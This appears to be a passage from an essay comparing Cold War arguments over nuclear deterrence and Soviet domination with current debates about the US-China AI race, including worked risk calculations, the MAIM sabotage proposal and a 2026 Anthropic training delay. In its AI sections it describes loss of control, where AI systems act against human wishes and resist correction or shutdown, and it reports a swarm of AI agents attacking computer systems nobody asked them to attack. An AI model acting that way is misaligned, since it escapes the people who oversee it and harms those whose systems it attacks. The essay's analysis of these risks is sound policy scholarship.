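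The split counts against the fear, which Russell and Hook both had in mind, that communist victories would produce one world empire, because it showed that a country could become communist and soon be Moscow's enemy. Hook had predicted such quarrels and argued that they showed surrender would not bring peace. They are better evidence for Russell's view that Moscow's rule would not last, since a world divided between hostile communist powers would have given their subjects more chances to escape.

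### Could the system change?

In *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, Kennan (1947) imagined the West containing Soviet power for ten to fifteen years and expected the strain to either break up the Soviet system or gradually mellow it. He also thought that the Kremlin was in no hurry and would accept barriers to its expansion, so the West could contain it without a war.

Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski took the opposite view in *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956). They defined a totalitarian regime by six features: an official ideology, a single mass party, a terroristic police, and monopolies over communications, weapons and the economy. They thought a regime with all six would tend to become more total over time and that its subjects had almost no hope of overthrowing it. By 1966, however, Brzezinski was writing that the Soviet system might degenerate.

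Jeane Kirkpatrick, a political scientist who later became Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, restated the claim in 1979. In a passage quoted in the National Post (2012), she wrote that the century's history gave "no grounds for expecting that radical totalitarian regimes will transform themselves". She was arguing that the United States should prefer traditional dictators, who might one day give way to democracy.

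Her claim fitted the record in 1979, but partly because Soviet troops had intervened when the Hungarian and Czechoslovak governments began to transform themselves. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, relaxed censorship, allowed contested elections and made clear that he would not send troops to rescue his allies. Between June and December 1989, communist governments lost control of Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania, with large-scale killing only in Romania. In August 1991 a group of senior officials tried to seize power in Moscow and failed within three days. The Soviet Union ceased to exist that December.

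The Soviet system mellowed after 1953 and broke up in 1991, much as Kennan had predicted, but this took 44 years, about three times as long as he had supposed. Few people expected the collapse. In a June 1989 poll that White cites, two-thirds of Americans disagreed that communism was dying out. Intelligence analysts had noticed the economic slowdown, and Berkowitz, in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, thinks they did about as well as anyone could reasonably expect.

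The Soviet collapse is the most important evidence for Russell's claim that tyrannies pass, because it shows that a totalitarian system can end without a war. But not all such systems end quickly. Communist parties still rule North Korea and Cuba under something like the old economic system, and those in China and Vietnam have changed their economies and kept power.

### What Soviet leaders wanted

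Documents opened since 1991 give little support to the fear that Moscow was planning an unprovoked attack on the West. Holloway reports that in 1950 Soviet and American planners imagined much the same war, in which the United States would bomb Soviet cities without winning and the Red Army would push the Western powers out of Europe and the Middle East. By 1960 both sides expected a war to start with massive nuclear strikes, and each hoped to strike first if it saw an attack coming.

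The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe, made aggressive war plans. A Czechoslovak plan from 1964 called for troops to reach Lyon on about the ninth day, across ground that nuclear weapons had just hit. A Polish map from 1979 shows an advance to the Rhine in a week. These plans assumed that NATO had attacked first. That assumption may have been a formality, but historians have not found a plan for a surprise attack in peacetime. Soviet officers were planning to win a war, but that alone does not show that Soviet leaders wanted to start one.

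Stalin was willing to use force when he thought the risk was low. In September 1949 his government told Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, not to attack the South, but in January 1950 Stalin changed his mind. Holloway thinks the communist victory in China influenced him more than the first Soviet bomb, which had added very little to his strength by then. American troops had also left South Korea in 1949. Hook could reasonably cite this as evidence that Soviet leaders would exploit a weakness but avoid a war they might lose.

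Khrushchev behaved much the same way over Berlin, making threats and then letting the deadlines pass. As his colleagues prepared to remove him in 1964, one of them drafted an indictment that mocked the threats, saying that nobody in Moscow was foolish enough "to fight for a 'free city of Berlin'". The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* had already reached a similar view in March 1963, concluding that the Soviet Union wanted to deter general war while pursuing its aims by means short of fighting with its own forces.

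Historians still disagree about how far Soviet aims went. John Lewis Gaddis, who revised his views after the archives opened, holds Stalin largely responsible for the Cold War and thinks his desire for security had no clear limit. Geoffrey Roberts thinks Stalin wanted friendly neighbours and continued cooperation with his wartime allies, and became harsher when he saw the West turning against him. Historians also disagree about Soviet military strength. Some scholars argue that the post-war Red Army could not have carried out an offensive into Western Europe, but Ojserkis concludes that it was superior there, even if Truman's officials overstated its advantage.

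If Gaddis is right, a disarmed Western Europe would have had much more to fear from Stalin than if Roberts is right. But the caution that Stalin and his successors showed about war with the United States matters more to the Cold War debate. It supports the case for a steady deterrent, both against advocates of preventive war and against those who thought an armed peace would soon break down. It gives less support to the case for disarmament, because Soviet leaders were wary of American power.

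### What Western arms contributed

Truman believed that the Korean War had saved Western Europe by making the United States rearm. He told a journalist in January 1953 that without the war, America would have disarmed completely, and "it would have been a cinch" for Stalin to take over the European nations one by one. Nobody can check this, because Soviet leaders never faced a disarmed West after 1949.

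The timing does not fit well with the common claim that the arms race bankrupted the Soviet Union. Soviet growth was already slowing in the early 1960s, twenty years before Reagan's build-up, and the CIA found that Soviet spending on weapons hardly grew from the mid-1970s to the early 1980s. Moynihan complained that the United States had gone into debt in the 1980s to arm itself against a country that was collapsing at home. Military spending was certainly a heavy burden on the Soviet Union, but it had been since the 1930s, before the country had any nuclear rival.

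Western arms may even have helped the Soviet system to last. Harrison describes an economy that the Bolsheviks built for a future war, under leaders who thought foreign and domestic enemies worked together. A visible enemy made secrecy and sacrifice easier to justify. Holloway finds that the American bomb made Stalin more careful but also more stubborn, because he was afraid of looking weak. But if the West had been less well armed, a Soviet leader might have expected to gain by intimidating Western Europe, and so had less reason to try Gorbachev's reforms. Either effect could have been larger, so the Soviet collapse is not good evidence for any particular level of Western armament.

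### The problem of a contained rival

The Soviet Union declined while richer and freer countries existed outside its control. The United States and its allies produced about three times as much as the Warsaw Pact in both 1960 and 1980. East Germans watched West German television. Soviet officials travelled abroad and could see how far behind their country was, and when Gorbachev's generation lost confidence in the system, they had another one to compare it with. The Soviet government also relied on Western grain, machinery and loans. If Moscow had ruled the world, there would have been no richer, freer countries to provide that comparison or those supplies and loans.

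The collapse therefore cannot settle how long a Soviet world would have lasted. Suppose an observer in 1958 thought there was a 50% chance that Soviet rule would decay wherever it existed, a 30% chance that it would decay only if it had richer rivals, and a 20% chance that it would not decay at all. These figures and the durations in the last column are invented.

| Possibility | Chance in 1958 | Chance after 1991 | How long a Soviet world would last |
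|---|---|---|---|
| Decays anywhere | 50% | 62.5% | 200 years |
| Decays only beside richer rivals | 30% | 37.5% | 10,000 years |
| Does not decay | 20% | 0% | 10,000 years |

The collapse rules out the last possibility but leaves the odds between the other two at five to three, because we would expect the collapse under either one. If humanity would otherwise have had ten thousand years ahead of it, and if life under Soviet rule is worth nothing, the expected loss from a Soviet world falls from 5,100 years to 3,875. Extinction goes from about 2.0 times as bad as domination to about 2.6 times. This strengthens Russell's case only a little, since the ratio would be 50 if Soviet rule were sure to end after two hundred years.

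Doing better requires knowing which causes of the decline came from inside, and several clearly did. Old leaders died and their successors disagreed, officials stopped believing what they said in public, and Lithuanians, Georgians and Ukrainians wanted their own states. A world government would have had far more nations to hold down. It would probably also have been even less efficient, because the Soviet bloc used foreign prices as a guide in its own trade, and a world government would have had none to copy when planning production. But a poor government can survive a long time if nobody outside can help its opponents. North Korea has already lasted longer than the Soviet Union did, despite a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people and a much richer South Korea next door.

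## How philosophers compared the two dangers in the 1980s

In the early 1980s, nobody knew that the Soviet Union would collapse within ten years. The United States was preparing to put new missiles in Western Europe, huge crowds marched against them, and moral philosophers returned to the question that had divided Russell and Hook. They treated it as a choice under uncertainty. They usually said that keeping the deterrent carried a smaller chance of the worse disaster, nuclear war, while giving it up carried a larger chance of a lesser one, Soviet domination of the West and perhaps of the world.

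### Lackey's casualty count

In "Missiles and Morals", published in the summer of 1982, Douglas Lackey compared the expected harm of three American policies: nuclear superiority, parity with the Soviet Union, and unilateral nuclear disarmament. He favoured disarmament.

Lackey (1985) later summarised the main step in *Immoral Risks*. A nuclear war would probably be two-sided if both sides had nuclear weapons, but if the United States had disarmed, the most likely nuclear war was a one-sided Soviet attack, which would end much sooner. He estimated that the two-sided war would cause at least fifteen times as many casualties. Deterrence was therefore better only if it made a two-sided war less than one-fifteenth as likely as a one-sided attack on a disarmed America. If the chance of that attack was 6%, for example, the chance of war under deterrence had to be below 0.4%, and Lackey did not believe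 it was that low.

He mainly counted lives lost, so Soviet domination mattered little unless it killed people. Counting domination as a harm in itself can reverse the result. Suppose a two-sided war would kill 150 million people, a one-sided attack would kill 10 million, and domination would be as bad as 50 million deaths. If deterrence carries a 2% risk of war, its expected harm is 3 million deaths. If disarming carries a 4% risk of attack, its expected harm is 400,000 deaths, but adding a 30% risk of domination raises that to the equivalent of 15.4 million.

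Gregory Kavka and Russell Hardin replied in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 1983. Both questioned the probabilities, above all how safe a disarmed America would be. Hardin also suggested to Jefferson McMahan, another philosopher who favoured disarmament, that Moscow might attack the United States to stop it from rearming, or might attack China once it no longer had to worry about Washington. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, answered that preventing rearmament would mean destroying every American nuclear reactor, and that the fallout would deter Moscow. He thought Moscow's concern for its reputation would protect China.

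Neither answer is very strong. Moscow could have bombed weapons factories and demanded inspection of the reactors. And in 1969 the Soviets sounded out reactions to a possible attack on China, which suggests that the American reaction mattered.

Lackey's *Disarmament Revisited* (1983) answered both critics in the same issue, and he repeated the fifteen-to-one argument in 1985. Nobody could settle the disagreement, because no nuclear power had ever disarmed while its rival stayed armed.

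### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

In a 1980 article, "Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice", Kavka had proposed a way to choose without knowing the probabilities. He argued that expected harm was the wrong test because calculating it requires numbers nobody had. He also argued that the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, was no better because it ignores how unlikely that outcome is.

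Kavka's alternative, the disaster avoidance principle, applies when every option might end in disaster. The chooser can confidently rank the disasters by how bad and how likely they are, but has no reliable figures for either. Kavka thought it rational in that situation to choose the option that "minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". He believed that nuclear war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination after disarmament, so he favoured deterrence even though war was the worse disaster.

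The principle fits some ordinary decisions. A patient might prefer an operation with a small risk of death to one with a much larger risk of permanent disability, because the first offers the better chance of getting well. But the principle applies only when the chance of escaping disaster is reasonable. Kavka conceded that if nuclear war were likely under deterrence, avoiding disaster would be "a rather forlorn hope" and limiting its severity would matter more.

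The principle does badly when the less likely disaster is far worse. Suppose one policy carries a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, and another a 2% chance of killing a million. Someone following the principle would choose the first, although its expected death toll is 80 million, compared with 20,000 for the second. Kavka could object that his chooser has no such figures, but people often know more than which disaster is worse and which is more likely. They may be unable to put a number on how bad extinction would be and still be sure that it is more than a hundred times as bad as losing a million people, and they would have to ignore that knowledge to follow the principle.

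McMahan also found that ranking the probabilities of the two disasters under each policy may not show which policy is safer. There are four probabilities, because each policy can lead to either disaster. Suppose deterrence carries a 10% risk of war and an 8% risk of domination, while disarmament carries a 1% risk of war and a 15% risk of domination. Disarmament then has the lower total, 16% against 18%. If disarmament's risk of domination were 40% instead, the ranking would be the same, but its total would be 41% and deterrence would be much safer.

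Kavka's conclusion follows from a ranking only if domination under deterrence is no more likely than war after disarmament. McMahan pointed out that supporters of deterrence had themselves warned that the Soviet Union could use small American weaknesses to force a surrender. Those warnings now look exaggerated, which strengthens Kavka's argument.

McMahan's own rule also avoids precise numbers. He held that a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely, as long as the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease and the side effects are not too serious. When the break-even ratio is about 1 or less, the rule implies that anyone who thinks war is clearly worse than domination should favor disarmament. He believed disarmament met this condition. If disarmament instead raised the risk of domination by 30 percentage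 points and cut the risk of war by only 10, the rule would not settle the question, and one would need to know how much worse war was.

### Extinction and future generations

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was "very much greater" than the difference between the first and second, though he believed most people think the opposite. He reasoned that the Earth will be habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so a war that killed everyone might prevent nearly all of human history.

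Parfit expected people with quite different values to agree that extinction would be much worse than a war that 1% of people survived. Utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. Others care little about the sum of happiness but value science, art and progress towards a just world, and the greatest achievements in these probably lie ahead. His comparison assumes that the surviving 1% could rebuild. If they could not, the war would be almost as bad as extinction.

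Parfit's reasoning, like Russell's, implies that how bad Soviet domination would be depends mainly on whether it would end, although Parfit did not include it among the outcomes he compared.

McMahan used the same concern for the future to argue against deterrence. He had to answer an objection David Watt made in The Times in January 1983. Watt wrote that if the risks of deterrence are worth taking for ourselves, we need not hesitate to take them for our descendants. His reason was that people who are never born lose nothing, whereas people born under Soviet rule suffer from it.

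McMahan replied, drawing on Parfit, that Soviet domination would change who married whom and when they had children. After some generations, nobody alive would have existed if the West had stayed free. As long as these people's lives were worth living, surrender would not have made them worse off, because without it they would not have been born. So the case for sparing future people from Soviet rule also has to appeal to how well the future goes, rather than to harm to particular people. McMahan thought that, by this standard, a future of lives worth living under Soviet rule was better than no future.

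McMahan also argued that creating people can benefit them. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create someone whose life was bound to be worse than no life. If this is because the life would be bad for that person, then a good life must be good for the person who gets it, which is some reason to create that person. By this argument alone, failing to settle a second planet would be as bad as extinction if both prevented the same number of lives. McMahan therefore added that extinction would also end human culture and make present lives much less meaningful.

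His reply to Watt is more convincing than the argument about benefits. Many people think we have a strong duty not to create miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones, and they would rather accept that asymmetry than a duty to have children. They can still value the survival of culture for its own sake.

### A worked comparison

A calculation can show which of these judgements matter most. An annual chance of war of 0.1% to 2% fits the Cold War evidence and gives a 3% to 45% chance over thirty years, the period McMahan had in mind. The other figures in the calculation are invented.

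| Input | Middle value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war under deterrence | 14% | 3% to 45% |
| Chance that a war causes extinction | 1% | 0.1% to 10% |
| Duration of Soviet domination | 200 years | 50 to 10,000 years |

Suppose also that disarming leaves a 1% chance of war and raises the chance of world domination from zero to 30%, and that humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years. Extinction would then lose 10,000 years of normal life for the whole world. A war that kills half of humanity, with numbers recovering steadily over two centuries, would lose the equivalent of 50 such years. If life under Soviet rule is worth half as much as normal life, 200 years of it would lose the equivalent of 100.

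With the middle values, a war loses 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 50, or about 150 years on average. The expected losses are then:

- Deterrence: 0.14 × 150 = 21 years
- Disarmament: 0.01 × 150 + 0.30 × 100 = about 31 years

Deterrence is better, but not by much. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Loss under deterrence | Loss after disarming | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| War risk 3% | 4 | 31 | Deterrence |
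| War risk 45% | 67 | 31 | Disarmament |
| Extinction chance 0.1% | 8 | 31 | Deterrence |
| Extinction chance 10% | 146 | 40 | Disarmament |
| Domination lasts 50 years | 21 | 9 | Disarmament |
| Domination lasts 10,000 years | 21 | 1,501 | Deterrence |
| A war with survivors kills a tenth of humanity | 15 | 31 | Deterrence |
| A war with survivors kills 99% | 28 | 32 | Deterrence |
| No risk of war after disarming | 21 | 30 | Deterrence |
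| 3% risk of war after disarming | 21 | 34 | Deterrence |

A different estimate of the chance of war, the chance of extinction or how long domination would last can reverse the answer. The number of people killed in a war with survivors barely affects it, because two-thirds of the average loss from war comes from the 1% chance that nobody survives. The small risk of war left after disarming also has little effect.

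The duration of domination has the largest effect, and the average duration depends mostly on the worst case. A 2% chance that Soviet rule would last as long as humanity adds 200 years to the average by itself. If humanity's future is a billion years long, as Parfit thought possible, only permanent losses matter much. With the other inputs at their middle values, the two policies are then equally good if the chance that a Soviet world would never end is about 0.9%, and deterrence is better if the chance is higher. The Soviet Union collapsed while it had richer rivals, so we can't infer from its collapse whether that chance was 0.1% or 5%.

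The results change if we count only people already alive. Suppose they have forty years left on average, a war with survivors kills half of them, and Soviet rule outlasts them all. The loss is then 2.8 years under deterrence and 6.2 under disarmament. Increasing the chance of extinction from 1% to 10% raises the loss under deterrence only to 3.1 years. The chance of extinction therefore matters mainly to people who accept something like McMahan's or Parfit's view of the future.

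McMahan claimed only that disarmament was better than deterrence as it stood, not that it was the best policy. He thought a minimal deterrent, the smallest arsenal that could reliably prevent a nuclear attack, might be better than both. If a minimal deterrent cut the chance of extinction to 0.1% without making war or domination more likely, its expected loss here would be 8 years, compared with 21 for the full arsenal and 31 for disarmament.

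### The objection to weighing the two evils

The Catholic philosopher Germain Grisez (1982) thought nobody could do a calculation like this one. In *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*, he wrote that there was "no common scale" for weighing being red against being dead. He thought people who claimed to have weighed such things chose first and then called their choice the lesser evil.

The worked comparison is open to that charge because it assumed that life under Soviet rule was worth half as much as normal life. If it was worth nine-tenths as much, disarming would lose about 7 years rather than 31, and would be the better policy. No experiment could show which fraction is right. But the two evils can be compared in at least some cases, since almost everyone would let the Soviets rule one village to prevent human extinction.

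Grisez developed the argument with the philosophers Joseph Boyle and John Finnis. In *Incoherence and Consequentialism (or Proportionalism)*, they held that if one option promised unqualifiedly more good than the others, there would be no free choice for a calculation to guide. The argument underestimates temptation, because people often see that one option is better overall and still want another that is better in one respect.

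Finnis, Boyle and Grisez had a separate objection that would stand even if someone found a common scale for the two dangers. They held that it is always wrong to intend to kill innocent people, and that a conditional intention is still an intention. Grisez compared deterrence to a terrorist who is ready to set off a bomb if his demands are refused but hopes he will not have to. *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987) argued that the Western deterrent ultimately depended on threats to destroy cities. Even if a president was secretly bluffing, the submarine crews had to be ready to fire.

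They concluded that the West must give up its deterrent at once, though they did not expect this to turn out well. According to The New York Review of Books, they thought the West would end up like Finland at best and like Poland or Czechoslovakia at worst, and they denied believing that it was better to be red than dead. Grisez's slogan was "Better anything than mortal sin".

Kavka accepted that retaliation might be wrong but denied that this made the threat wrong. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), he argued that when enough is at stake, the consequences largely determine what one ought to do, even if nobody can calculate them reliably. It could then be right to intend an act that would be wrong to carry out, if the intention prevented the disaster. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan also rejected the argument from wrongful intentions, though he wanted to abolish the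 deterrent.

The prohibition may also allow some nuclear weapons. Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), thought a country could legitimately use them to intercept missiles or as depth charges against submarines. Grisez had already argued that an acceptable deterrent would have to be able to win a large nuclear war, and he doubted that the United States could build one without an all-out arms race. A smaller force that threatened no cities would avoid his moral objection, but it might deter less. A government considering it would still have to estimate the risks of war and domination.

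## How writers on AI use the Cold War argument

Writers on AI now ask how much risk of losing control of AI the United States should accept to stay ahead of China, a question much like the one that divided philosophers in the 1980s. Most of them have in mind superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. They fear it could give China a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all its rivals. Loss of control takes the place of nuclear war in the argument. It means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them, which in the worst case would kill everyone.

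In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military supremacy. A government that cares only about its own survival considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead.

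For someone who thinks extinction is worse than Chinese rule, the choice depends on how much worse. Suppose China would also lose control one time in ten. Holding back then carries a 2% risk of loss of control and an 18% risk of Chinese domination of the world. Going ahead adds 8 percentage points to the first risk and eliminates the second, so it is worthwhile only for someone who thinks loss of control is less than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese domination.

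### The case for staying ahead

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early case for staying ahead of China. At the time, he thought Chinese models were at best as good as those of second-tier American companies. He used the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead of 20 or 30 years could do. The American-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could still protect nuclear forces.

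Aschenbrenner also feared that a dictator with robot soldiers and police could rule permanently, because he would no longer have to worry about coups or revolts. This went further than Hook's worry that a communist world would contain no free country to help its resisters. Loss of belief among officials helped end Soviet rule, but a dictator who did not need human enforcers could survive it.

He thought a lead would help with safety too. A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead, for example by stopping for six months to check that it could control its systems, while a country two months ahead could not. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because a country that secretly broke the treaty could win if a few months' lead were decisive. Once an American victory was clear, Washington would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting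 safety rules.

This offer resembles Russell's plan of the 1940s to use the American nuclear monopoly to bring the Soviet Union into a world order on Western terms. Aschenbrenner proposes no ultimatum, but his offer works only if China knows it has lost. He also goes further than Hook, because he expects the leading country to be able to destroy its rival's deterrent. That prospect would give Beijing a reason to attack early, and he acknowledges that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous".

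Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, compares two possible futures. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls on AI chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models by training on their outputs, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic prefers the first partly for safety, because in a close race companies would feel pressure to skip tests and governments might hesitate to regulate. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects the talks to go best when the United States is well ahead. It warns that the chance to secure such a lead may not last.

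The paper does not mention the Cold War, but its recommendation is close to that of NSC 68, which called for a build-up rather than a war as the American lead shrank. Export controls also resemble containment, since they hold a rival back without fighting. But Kennan expected the Soviet system to break up or mellow, and Anthropic makes no such forecast about China. It describes an ongoing contest with no set end, which leaves open how long the lead would have to last. The company would also profit from policies that weaken its Chinese competitors, which is a good reason to check its claims but does not make them false.

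The argument in both texts depends on the leader using some of its lead to work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that it would. They point out that the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

### The warning about "better dead than Red"

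*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" as a warning. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They take the slogan to have meant that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They fear similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI rather than fall behind a rival. If several powers did this, the result would be "global Russian roulette". For example, if two powers each ran an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would lose control is 19%.

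Even officials who thought extinction worse than defeat could accept such a risk, if they believed that racing made Chinese domination much less likely.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the physicist Arthur Compton as a better example. Some scientists on the American atomic bomb project feared that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton said he would accept a risk of at most three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues date this to after Germany's defeat. But Katzke and Futerman quote Compton as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which makes more sense if Germany could still have won. If so, he was comparing extinction with foreign domination, as Russell and Hook did later. If he thought the bomb would cut the risk of Nazi domination by 10 percentage points, his limit implies that he considered extinction about 33,000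 times as bad.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that aims to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear stand-off. A rival that lost control of superintelligence could kill everyone, and one that kept control could dominate everyone, so each government has a motive to stop the other. The threats would escalate roughly as follows:

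1. Spies find out what the rival project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training of its models.
3. Open cyberattacks disable its data centres or their power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think a project could not protect itself for long. Burying a large data centre could take three to five times as long as building one above ground, and hackers and insiders could still reach it. They want governments to keep the stand-off stable by making clear in advance what they would do at each step and by building data centres far from cities. Inspections would help prevent attacks on ordinary AI services. They reject a voluntary moratorium because nobody could verify it, much as Hook rejected disarmament without controls.

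MAIM draws on Schelling's idea that arms control should make deterrence steadier, and its supporters compare an agreement not to fortify data centres with the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. But MAIM is preventive, because a state would threaten to attack a rival that had not attacked anyone. This more closely resembles the American plans in 1964 to bomb China's nuclear sites, except that each side would openly threaten the other. The American planners also knew that the sites were for making bombs, while a government considering sabotage would have to judge whether the model in training was dangerous.

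Hendrycks and colleagues cite those plans as a precedent. They also cite Russell, who they say proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. This overstates his position, since he mostly proposed threatening war to make Moscow accept international control. That proposal is a better precedent for MAIM than preventive strikes are, because it also relied on a threat he hoped would never be carried out.

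Other writers want to depend less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to MAIM, recommends mutual restraint and reassurance. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever happens instead of racing or trying to slow the race. Their approach resembles building nuclear forces that can survive a first strike.

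### Would a rival attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, examines what might lead a country to attack a rival's AI projects. It considers AI that can match or exceed human abilities and sets out the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely. The newsletter Import AI summarizes the paper as finding that the race does make war more likely, "if people believe in powerful AI". The newsletter sees a trap in this for people who advise governments, because leaders who learn how powerful AI could become may take more care with their own projects but may also become more willing to attack someone else's.

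Rendall and colleagues think many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes an attack less likely but loss of control more likely. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. But they argue that if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, leaders might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba. Leaders might accept a larger risk than Kennedy did, because the United States would have stayed far ahead even with Soviet missiles in Cuba, while a decisive strategic advantage would leave the loser at the winner's mercy.

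The 1964 debate over China's bomb is a close parallel, except that China can now strike the United States. If American officials thought an attack was too risky in 1964, their successors have much more reason to think so now.

### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumptions of those who want to race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, but they argue that racing is self-defeating. The United States could race without a serious risk of war only if China did not understand the stakes, if Washington could hide its project, or if China expected to win. If China did not understand the stakes, the United States would have no need to race. Hiding such a large project would be very hard. And if China expected to win, the race would be so close that neither country could spare time for safety.

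Loss of control would also be most likely if AI advanced in a sudden leap, which is the situation that makes racing attractive. Rivals could match gradual progress, so a decisive advantage requires a leap, but a leap leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the new system. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China. Eisenhower and Fromm had also feared for American freedom, but nuclear weapons were of little use for ruling one's own country.

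Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, a country's payoff is 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will hold back. If racing alone is worth 9, that chance must be above 50%, and if racing alone is worth more than 10, the country should race whatever its rival does. A leader who thinks loss of control is unlikely could well value winning that highly.

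Their remedy is verified restraint on both sides, which is closer to the controlled disarmament that Russell and Hook both said they wanted in 1958 than to unilateral disarmament.

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race: that China overtakes the United States, that the race leads to war, and that humans lose control of AI. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, since its public statements and behaviour do not suggest it. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of a Chinese race almost entirely to "US-associated actors". The story recalls the missile gap, though a government's intentions are much harder to check than estimates of Soviet missiles, which could eventually be compared with photographs. Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips, but a country might spend that much for economic reasons.

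The three authors recommend sharing safety research with China, as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so sharing makes sense even if China gives nothing in return. They also hope it would signal goodwill, as Osgood hoped his small concessions would. The signal would probably be weaker than his, because the United States gives up little by sharing safety research.

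### A six-week delay

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

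On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reprints the passage on the delay. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

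The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, though he thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared it to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

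The delay resembles the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 more than disarmament, because it is small and Anthropic can reverse it quickly. But a company is making it, mainly as an example to other American companies and to Congress rather than to Beijing. It is also harder to verify than a halt to nuclear explosions. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between models.

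Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. He supposed that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. Barraclough made a similar objection to British disarmament. But stopping could be the better choice if it might persuade the others to stop too. If a general halt had a 95% chance of going well, stopping would be better as long as the chance that everyone followed was above about 57%.

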